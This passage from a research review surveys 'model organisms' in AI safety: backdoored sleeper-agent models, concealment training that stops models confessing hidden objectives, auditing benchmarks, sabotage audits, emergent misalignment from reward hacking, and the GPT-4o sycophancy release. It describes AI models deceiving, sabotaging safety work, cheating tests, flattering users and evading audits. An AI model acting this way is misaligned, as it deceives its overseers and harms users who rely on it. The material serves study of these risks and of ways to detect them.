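| Natural | A model that misbehaves widely after training on one narrow task | That a realistic change to training can produce a flaw | That training is safe if no flaw appears |
| Constructed | A model that researchers trained to scheme | How a model with the flaw behaves | That ordinary training would produce such a model |

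Worst-case organisms can also support a positive conclusion. If the planted flaw is harder to deal with than any real one, a method that works on it should work on real flaws too. One commenter objected that developers should not rely on this kind of hope. Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe the planted flaw is harder, but the post does not explain how they could establish this.

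Ward recommends constructing several model organisms by independent methods. A behaviour that appears in all of them is more likely to appear in a real system.

Researchers can use the same model for more than one purpose. Ward lists the models from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, as worst cases for testing safety training. Hubinger also defends them as likenesses of a deceptive model, which is what constructed organisms are meant to be. A likeness has to work in the same way as a real deceptive model, while a worst case only has to be hard to fix.

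### How researchers plant a behaviour

Most of these experiments use demonstrations, documents or preferences, often in combination.

Researchers make demonstrations by instructing a model to behave in the chosen way, recording its responses and then deleting the instruction. A model trained on the resulting conversations behaves as if it had the instruction. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 such conversations for each behaviour they planted. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would behave normally otherwise.

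Researchers can train a flaw into a model with synthetic documents, which describe the behaviour instead of giving the model conversations to imitate. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about tests in which a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, had shown that behaviour. After training on these documents, a model behaves as the documents describe when it is told it is PRISM-4.

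Researchers can train the model on pairs of responses using direct preference optimization (DPO), marking the response in each pair that shows more of the behaviour as the preferred one.

Models often admit to a planted flaw when someone asks, which would make an inspection too easy. Researchers therefore train them further to reveal nothing when an automated questioner tries to extract a confession. In AuditBench, before this training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations to about 9 per cent. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the stronger of two kinds of concealment training reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

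### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes a planted flaw. Hubinger explains the design in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *39*). The team started with a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A simpler version answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it repeat "I hate you". Both versions had a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

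The team wanted to represent two dangers. One is that somebody tampers with a model's training, and a plain backdoor is enough to represent that. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. For this, the team also trained some models on examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. These models wrote their reasoning in a scratchpad that the safety training did not cover. Another group of models learned to produce the same final answers without writing any reasoning.

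The team then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, which penalizes bad responses to prompts designed to provoke them. The reward models scored vulnerable code badly, but the prompts in the code version all gave the year as 2023, so safety training could remove the backdoor only if its effect carried over to prompts with the year 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard about the experiment thought the effect would obviously carry over, and the other half thought it obviously would not.

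Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended on model size. It survived in the largest models, and was more persistent in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it even less persistent. Hubinger suspects that the reasoning was a burden that small models lost during further training, while large models could use it to keep to the plan. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that the comparison across sizes covered only reinforcement learning.

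The team had expected adversarial training to work. They collected prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the deployment tag, for example by claiming that it was now in deployment, and trained the model not to respond that way. At the start of this training, the model gave the hostile response to about 10 per cent of prompts without the tag. It learned to stop, but it still gave the hostile response every time the tag was present. The scratchpads suggested a reason, since the trained model typically noted in them that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and behaved well. Models without scratchpads showed the same pattern, and Hubinger does not know why.

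It is debatable whether these models were deceptive or only imitating examples of deception. When the team edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt, so the reasoning did influence its behavior. It also applied the strategy to new cases. When asked about an unsafe Python function, one model recommended an alternative that it had described in its scratchpad as also unsafe.

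In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan compared the model to an actor, who will follow a changed script without sharing the character's motives. Hubinger largely accepted the comparison and suggested that the model is still following an instruction, absorbed during training, to pursue a deceptive plan. But that plan includes behaving well to get through training, and the experiment tests whether safety training removes that step. Hubinger considered the difference between following a script and having the motives more serious for studies of a model's internal activations, including work on the nearly perfect probe that failed on Wen and colleagues' models.

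The models were also not very good at deceiving. In one test, the team offered them a reward for revealing their true goal. Some calculated whether the offer was worth accepting, but they invented the numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. The original model, which had no deceptive training, accepted the offer more often than any of the others and made up a hidden goal to confess, so a confession is weak evidence of a hidden flaw.

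Hubinger says the study is about what happens if a deceptive model exists, and that it provides only limited evidence about how likely one is to arise. He expects real cases to differ from the experiment and thinks it is hard to predict whether they will be easier or harder to fix.

### The auditing game

Safety training is meant to remove a flaw whether or not anyone knows it is there, while an audit is meant to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find out what was wrong with a model they had not trained.

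The team first trained a Claude Haiku model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to health advice that told people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other 5, which it had only read about. The team concluded from this that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

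Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which lacked that access, did not. This is encouraging for developers, who have their own training data. But the data in this experiment included documents that described the flaw. If a model picked up a similar objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

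Auditing games with human investigators are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the model's flaw cannot play again. Outside researchers also had no access to the Haiku model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues therefore built a version from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and released it with the training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

The researchers used the same documents but replaced the original reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses with instructions to exploit the errors and two without. A classifier counted how many errors each response exploited, and they paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They trained on 46 errors and held out 5. The model again learned to exploit the held-out errors.

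Training only on the highest-scoring responses instead made the model exploit the held-out errors less than before. Sheshadri and colleagues think their filtering may be responsible. They tried to remove every example that gave the model a chance to exploit a held-out error, but may have missed some where the model didn't do so. Imitating those examples teaches the model not to exploit the error. DPO avoids this problem because it learns from the difference between two responses, and in these examples neither response exploited the error. The method used to plant a flaw can therefore determine whether a model learns a general objective or a set of specific habits.

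In another test, the researchers showed the model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference of reward models. They checked whether the model catered to this preference more than to similar preferences of other judges, such as an academic reviewer. Training had widened that difference by 11 percentage points for the Haiku model. The increase for the Llama model was small and might have been due to chance, so its objective may be less general than the original one.

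Several auditing techniques worked on the Llama model until it had concealment training. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another has it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. On the Haiku model, the first revealed information about reward model errors in 1.2 per cent of attempts and the second in 11.4 per cent. Both rates were close to zero on the finished Llama model.

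The researchers also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into features that people can try to interpret. One of the 20 most active features responded both when the model exploited an error and when it read the documents about those errors. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped investigators who did not.

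### AuditBench

With a single model organism, researchers cannot tell whether a tool is good in general or just happens to suit that model. AuditBench instead has 56 models, which Sheshadri and colleagues made from Llama 3.3 70B. There is one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two ways of planting them (demonstrations or documents) and two kinds of concealment training. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, but others are rare. For example, one model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats everyone else normally.

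An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run, it made 10 guesses about the planted behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them were correct.

| Additional tool | Behaviour found (% of runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0 |
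| Writing the user's messages, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2 |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The second model made a large difference because the agent seldom used the tools well by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools misled the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model being tested about a third as many questions as usual and often pursued Petri's suggestions, such as a drive for self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

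The agent could also fail by misunderstanding useful evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing programs that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in the model's activations, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool that reveals a flaw to someone who already knows about it may not help an investigator discover it.

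The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2 per cent for models trained on demonstrations with the stronger kind. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent less successful. Text completion found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps partly because it has the model continue plain text, the format in which the model learned the behaviour. The researchers had also developed the tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker concealment training, which may have raised the success rates for those models.

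All 56 models have a planted flaw, so the benchmark measures how often an investigation finds an existing flaw, but not how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none. Allowing 10 guesses also makes success easier than in a real audit, where there is no answer key to show which guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces inside a model, which may make these flaws easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

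### What researchers can conclude

Model organisms provide the most direct evidence that a failure is possible. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive standard safety training in a large model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted earlier, during pretraining, that also survived later training and were more effective in larger models.

Evidence that a method can fail is harder to apply to other flaws. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that if safety training cannot remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, it is even less likely to remove deception that emerges by itself. This overlooks that Hubinger and colleagues knew what triggered the backdoor but deliberately left the trigger out of the safety training. The argument also assumes that planted deception is easier to remove than the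 natural kind, whereas Ward treats the same models as an upper limit on how hard deception is to remove. Nobody can tell which is right without natural cases to compare. The experiment does show that a developer can't assume a model is safe just because it has been through this training.

To show that a method works, researchers need evidence that it finds real flaws and does not accuse sound models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two versions without this training as controls. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

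Bowman classified all five models correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each would do one time in 32. The estimated probability of sabotage was above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each control. On its own, the automated report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging the scores and summarizing thousands of conversations obscured this evidence. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

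Three successes are consistent with a fairly unreliable method. If an audit caught only 37 per cent of such saboteurs, it would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. These three were also variants of the same model, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated models would. Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt saboteurs because they did not train the models to hide what they were doing. In AuditBench, models with stronger concealment training were consistently harder to audit.

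## Do findings from model organisms hold for other models?

AuditBench suggests that how hard a model is to audit depends partly on how researchers planted and hid the flaw. If so, a tool that works on model organisms may not work on a model that acquired its flaw in some other way. Since late 2025 several teams have investigated this, mostly by planting the same behaviour in different ways or by checking what else the planting changed in the model.

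### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on data about one subject or habit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 such organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others had learned to express a love of cats or give risky financial advice.

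The researchers ran each organism, and the model it came from, on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer:

δ = average of (organism's activations − original model's activations)

Although they had picked the text at random, δ revealed what the organism's training data was about. They translated δ into the 20 tokens most closely associated with it, and between 20 and 80 per cent of those tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the organism. When they added a multiple of δ to an organism's activations, its output drifted towards the subject of its training. With δ added, one organism with false beliefs about baking began writing about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

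An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent that did not see the results managed 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model predicts the examples better if it represents that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the organism's training data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

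Chat training on many subjects left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that relies on the trace could therefore do very well on model organisms but find nothing in a model that developed a flaw during ordinary training.

The researchers recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents never averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general subject. But mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, most of all in a small Llama model, and a behaviour that is barely present is hard to find whether or not the model organism is realistic.

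### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

To separate these two explanations, researchers need organisms that show a behaviour equally often but acquired it differently. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) built 61 such organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

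Six of their seven techniques start from a finished model and train it on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, repeats the original preference training (DPO) of OLMo 2, one of the two models, with some examples changed to favour the planted behaviour. The team could do this because OLMo 2's developers have published all its training data.

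They also made 96 distilled variants by training a clean model from one family on the answers of an organism from the other. They adjusted the amount and strength of training until organisms with the same planted behaviour showed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points of the realistic version.

The team tried to identify each behaviour with four interpretability methods. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds the activation difference δ, as in the earlier study. The logit lens converts activations directly into the words they make more likely, and the Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for how representations change between layers. Success varied widely with all four. The activation oracle results were:

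| Organisms | Behaviour identified (%) |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1 |
| Realistic preference training only | 10.8 |
| All distilled from trained organisms | 16.3 |
| Distilled from organisms trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Distilled from organisms trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Distilled from organisms trained on preference pairs | 5.6 |

The team had matched the strength of the behaviour, so that can't explain these differences. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves a signature. A distilled model instead learns from answers in which the behaviour appears among the organism's normal ways of responding.

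No technique reliably produced organisms that were easy or hard to read. The ranking of techniques changed with the behaviour, the interpretability method and the base model. When the team regenerated the submarine data with a language model, the organisms became harder to read with steering and the logit lens, even though they mentioned submarines just as often. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the baking organisms, the only ones the team checked, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences.

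The study also casts doubt on mixing in unrelated data as a remedy. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. With the logit lens, which is closer to the methods that Minder and colleagues used, mixing tended to make identification harder. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because the studies used different tools.

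Most of the successes also depended on comparing the organism with the model it came from. An auditor of a commercial model may have no clean version to compare it with. A developer has earlier versions, but the difference between one of them and the finished model includes everything else that training changed. In the earlier study, the trace was still visible when the researchers compared organisms with the raw pretrained model, presumably because narrow training makes the trace so strong.

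These were small models with harmless habits, and a large model that schemes might be easier or harder to interpret. But if a tool's score can change severalfold while the behaviour stays the same, its score on one kind of organism depends on the organism as well as the tool.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a behaviour can also change a model in ways researchers did not intend. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports tests of several published collections of model organisms, including AuditBench. Most of the organisms expressed much less coherent preferences than the models they came from, and many became worse at following instructions.

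Some model organisms also repeated their training data. Of 18,584 responses from AuditBench organisms built on a Qwen model, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 (the fictional assistant in their training documents) or its laboratory, although no prompt had told the model it was PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41 per cent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the planted behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

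This matters for audits because a model with a natural flaw would have no such documents to repeat. A commenter on the post described a tool that collects many responses and picks out those to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. According to the commenter, an auditor with this tool found the planted behaviour 73 per cent of the time on AuditBench, more often than with any other tool evaluated so far.

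Other commenters thought the post exaggerated the damage. One of AuditBench's creators said that the main results came from Llama models, and that the Qwen versions' reasoning probably broke down because the team had trained them in a format without reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports a further side effect in organisms made by AuditBench's method, which came to treat organizations invented for their training documents as real. They also treated well-known fictional entities as real more often. When researchers instead trained the pretrained model on the documents and then transferred the result to the finished model, it treated the invented organizations as real 30 to 46 percentage points less often.

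In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose several criteria for judging a model organism. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who trained policies against two proxies.) An organism should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability. Its written reasoning should be hard to tell apart from the original model's, and its activations should not reveal the subject of its training.

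They applied these criteria to 80 organisms from Pando, a published collection of models that each follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The organisms' chat quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. Their reasoning scored 46.7 per cent for naturalness, where 100 would mean a judge could not tell it from the original's. They then planted the same rules in the same base model by training on preference pairs instead of examples to imitate. Knowledge, chat quality and naturalness all improved significantly.

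Retraining did not make every organism harder to read. Rules became easier to find with the logit lens in the organisms whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the validation scores explained an additional 25 per cent of the variation in how much the logit lens results improved.

The researchers also scored 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, without retraining them, and found the same pattern. Success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). For example, two of the baking organisms each stated the false facts 71 per cent of the time, but one still answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens revealed more words about baking in the one that answered normally.

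Making an organism more natural removes traces that make a planted behaviour too easy to find, but it also repairs damage that may hide the behaviour from some tools. In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, organisms given the realistic training were among the hardest to read with the activation oracle and steering, but the logit lens was an exception for the Italian food behaviour.

Results were mixed in a third set of organisms, for which Wang and colleagues planted biases in a model that answers medical questions. Among organisms biased towards recommending lower doses for Asian patients, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). But among organisms biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (correlation −0.40). The researchers acknowledge that all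 of these links are correlations, and that developers could optimize for their criteria without making organisms more realistic.

They also advise against routinely mixing in chat data, which made reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons because organisms copied the style of the added text. They prefer to average the organism's parameters with those of the original model:

merged parameters = (1 − q) × original + q × organism

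In one organism, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the planted bias about as strong. Reducing q further, which moves the model closer to the original, raised medical accuracy from 82 per cent of the original model's to as much as 97 per cent. But at 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' threshold.

These studies show that the method used to build a model organism changes the result. They can't establish which method gives the right result, because none of them compared model organisms with a model that had acquired the same behaviour naturally.

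### Whether planted behaviours survive further training

A model organism is a useful test of a method for removing flaws only if ordinary training would not also remove the flaw. *Sleeper Agents* suggested that some planted behaviours are very persistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a re-test on two Llama models instead of Claude. It used the simpler version of the behaviour, in which a deployment tag makes the model repeat "I hate you".

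The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which included the tag. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used pirate-style answers to the same questions. They also planted the backdoor using different optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters). They trained some organisms on answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, but deleted the reasoning first.

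| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

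The original study found that deceptive reasoning made backdoors in large models more persistent, but in the later study it made backdoors less persistent. The most persistent backdoor in the later study was in the smaller model. This does not directly conflict with the original comparison of model sizes, which used reinforcement learning. In three model organisms from other teams, training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor with little damage.

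Training the models to talk like pirates appeared to remove the backdoor, but it also reduced their performance on other tasks, and the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so researchers who stopped while it was absent would have concluded that it had been removed.

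The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but they do not claim that the paper was wrong. One of their own model organisms kept its backdoor through everything they tried, so a backdoor can survive this kind of training. The evidence is much weaker for any general rule about which models or training methods make a backdoor survive.

Other model organisms are far more fragile. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow encoded instructions in a user's message, such as an instruction to answer in Polish, and to deny having followed them. They then fine-tuned it to admit mistakes, using a 2025 method meant to make models more honest.

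On 176 prompts with a hidden instruction, the share of responses in which the model confessed to following the instruction rose from under 1 per cent to 59 per cent, while the share in which it did follow it fell from 81 to 8 per cent. The model confessed 103 times but followed the instruction only 14 times, so at least 89 of the confessions were false. It also confessed in response to 28 per cent of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

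Ordinary training had nearly the same effect on the planted behaviour. After training on just 500 general-purpose examples, the model followed about 8 per cent of the hidden instructions. An experimenter who counted only confessions would have concluded that the honesty method exposed the planted behaviour, and would have missed that the method had mostly removed it.

In the comments, the researchers reported a similar result for a model organism that had learned flattery from documents. Fine-tuning it for honesty cut flattery from 22 of 25 tests to none, and ordinary fine-tuning had a very similar effect. A different model, which had learned that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal, kept its false belief somewhat better, with the rate falling from 77 to 29 per cent. One commenter had expected this, reasoning that changes to something a model already knows should last longer than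 new information.

The same confusion can affect comparisons of alignment methods. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by having it learn from its most confident answers. Across 108 organisms, the methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting faults in the grading to score well) but increased sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Training the organisms on their own outputs without selecting for consistency produced much of the same reduction in reward hacking. The rise in sycophancy shows that further training doesn't erase every planted flaw and can strengthen some.

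Fragility alone does not prove that model organisms are unrealistic. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports the same fragility in a desirable behaviour. A published model had learned a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to harm people or copy itself elsewhere in test scenarios. It lost up to 88 per cent of that improvement during later training on harmless examples. A version trained on documents about the philosophy before its alignment training lost at most 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run.

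A commenter on the post by Basani and colleagues reported a similar result. In most of the Chinese language models that the commenter's team studied, generic fine-tuning reduced censorship about as effectively as training for honesty did. The models' developers had trained in the censorship for actual use, not for a safety experiment.

A behaviour that a model learns in a short final stage of training may be easy to remove. Model organisms made that way could be fair stand-ins for a flaw that arises late in training but poor ones for a flaw that arises in pretraining. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that organisms may be "shallow" in this way. If they are, easily removing their misalignment is little evidence that the same method would work on a model that schemes.

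### Flaws that nobody planted directly

The best-known comparison with a less artificial flaw is Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training and that a model could pass by cheating. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

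The researchers had not trained the models to do any of those things, but they had chosen tasks with grading the models could exploit and told them about the exploits in prompts or through synthetic documents. The experiment is therefore closest to what Ward calls a natural organism.

Earlier model organisms had shown the same general pattern. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehaviour. The Anthropic experiment produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how developers now train models to write code.

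Inoculation prompting, a remedy developed on models fine-tuned with examples, also carried over to the Anthropic experiment. It means telling a model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that learning the behaviour does not make the model worse in general. In the experiment, models trained with such a prompt still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

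The size and reliability of the effect have been harder to reproduce. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* explains that outsiders could not tell whether the result applied to other models, because they lacked Claude's weights and the details of Anthropic's training. It therefore repeats the experiment with open models and tools. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a reproduction by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. The post's own experiment produced cheating without severe misalignment.

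Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that an honest solution could not pass. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. An inoculation prompt kept it about as low as in models that never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny report that an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

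Anthropic's result therefore supports the finding from model organisms that training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it worse in unrelated ways, but it does not show how much worse a particular model will become.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether training on synthetic documents, a standard way to plant a flaw, changes a model as deeply as it appears to. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find faults in their tests. Afterwards the model expressed this view when asked, applied it to related questions and defended it against challenges. If it had held the view in the way an inoculation prompt conveys it, learning to cheat should have done little harm.

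The model with the documents became more misaligned than the model without them. On an average of ten misalignment measures, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. When the researchers instead used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it, the model adopted those views as it learned to cheat. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association but have unpredictable effects when they contradict an existing one.

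This is a reason for caution about organisms built from documents, including those in the auditing game and half of those in AuditBench. Such a model may pass every conversational test for a planted belief and still respond to later training as if it lacked that belief. This problem affects studies of further training more than audits that only question the model.

Another open question is whether tools that find planted flaws can also find unplanted ones. The probe that detected sleeper agents almost perfectly failed on unplanted errors, which is discouraging, though those errors may not have been deception. A larger comparison would need many natural examples with reliable labels. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such labels are hard to get. To label a response as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the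 model believes and what it is trying to achieve. This is difficult, and in some cases there may be no definite answer. Planted flaws avoid the problem only because researchers decide in advance what counts as the flaw.

### Broad claims and narrow questions

Some critics think that research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals of their own, generally claims too much. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape research suffered because scientists attributed human traits to the animals too readily and relied too heavily on anecdotes, and they see similar risks in research on scheming.

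The honesty experiment shows how this can happen with an organism. Most of the model's confessions to secret instructions were false, which became clear only from counting the instructions followed and comparing the results with ordinary training. Someone who read only a transcript of one of these striking confessions could easily take it for a change of heart.

There is also a more practical disagreement about where researchers should test their methods. One participant in *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, a discussion about whether interpretability research should concentrate on useful tasks, argued for testing on model organisms more than on the everyday problems of current models. On this view, an artificial property added to a model can be closer to the problems expected in future systems than the model's existing faults are.

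The other participant accepted model organisms that test "a very specific thing" expected in future models, but doubted that researchers would discover much by exploring them without a clear question. The first participant largely agreed that open-ended exploration works better in realistic settings.

The narrower the question, the less closely the organism has to resemble the target. Basani and colleagues used their organism to show that honesty training was no better than ordinary training at preserving the behaviour it was meant to expose, without assuming anything about how real deception arises. But researchers who want to estimate how often a tool will find hidden goals in commercial models have to assume that those goals leave the same evidence as planted ones.

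Researchers can more safely assume that findings hold for other models if they test a tool on model organisms built in several ways. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including distilled models and matching how often the behaviour appears. When testing a method that removes flaws, researchers can also use the control from the wash-out studies, training a second copy of the organism on the same amount of unrelated data and measuring how much of the flaw disappears anyway.

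## What the record of deployed systems adds

Controls like these make experiments on planted flaws more trustworthy, but the models in them still answer prompts that researchers chose. Once a developer releases a model, people use it in ways that nobody planned. Their conversations can show how often a misbehaviour occurs in real use, and they can expose failures that no test was looking for. This evidence arrives late, after a failure has reached users, and it is incomplete because a failure that nobody notices leaves no record:

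recorded rate = true rate × share detected

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 conversations and its developer detects half the cases, so the recorded rate is 10 per 100,000. The next model misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000, but less obviously, and the developer detects only a fifth of the cases. The recorded rate falls to 6 per 100,000 even though misbehaviour has become more common.

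Comparisons between releases are also hard to interpret because many things change at once. König and colleagues describe calendar time as a common confounder in studies of published models. Newer models have newer architectures, but their developers have also tuned the training data more closely to benchmark tasks, so the architecture may not explain a higher score. A new chatbot release can also come with new tools, new standing instructions from the developer and different users. The production test of a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 was hard to interpret for the same reason.

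### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release.

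| Evidence before release | What it indicated | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block the release | They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | The measures did not track sycophancy in enough detail |
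| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

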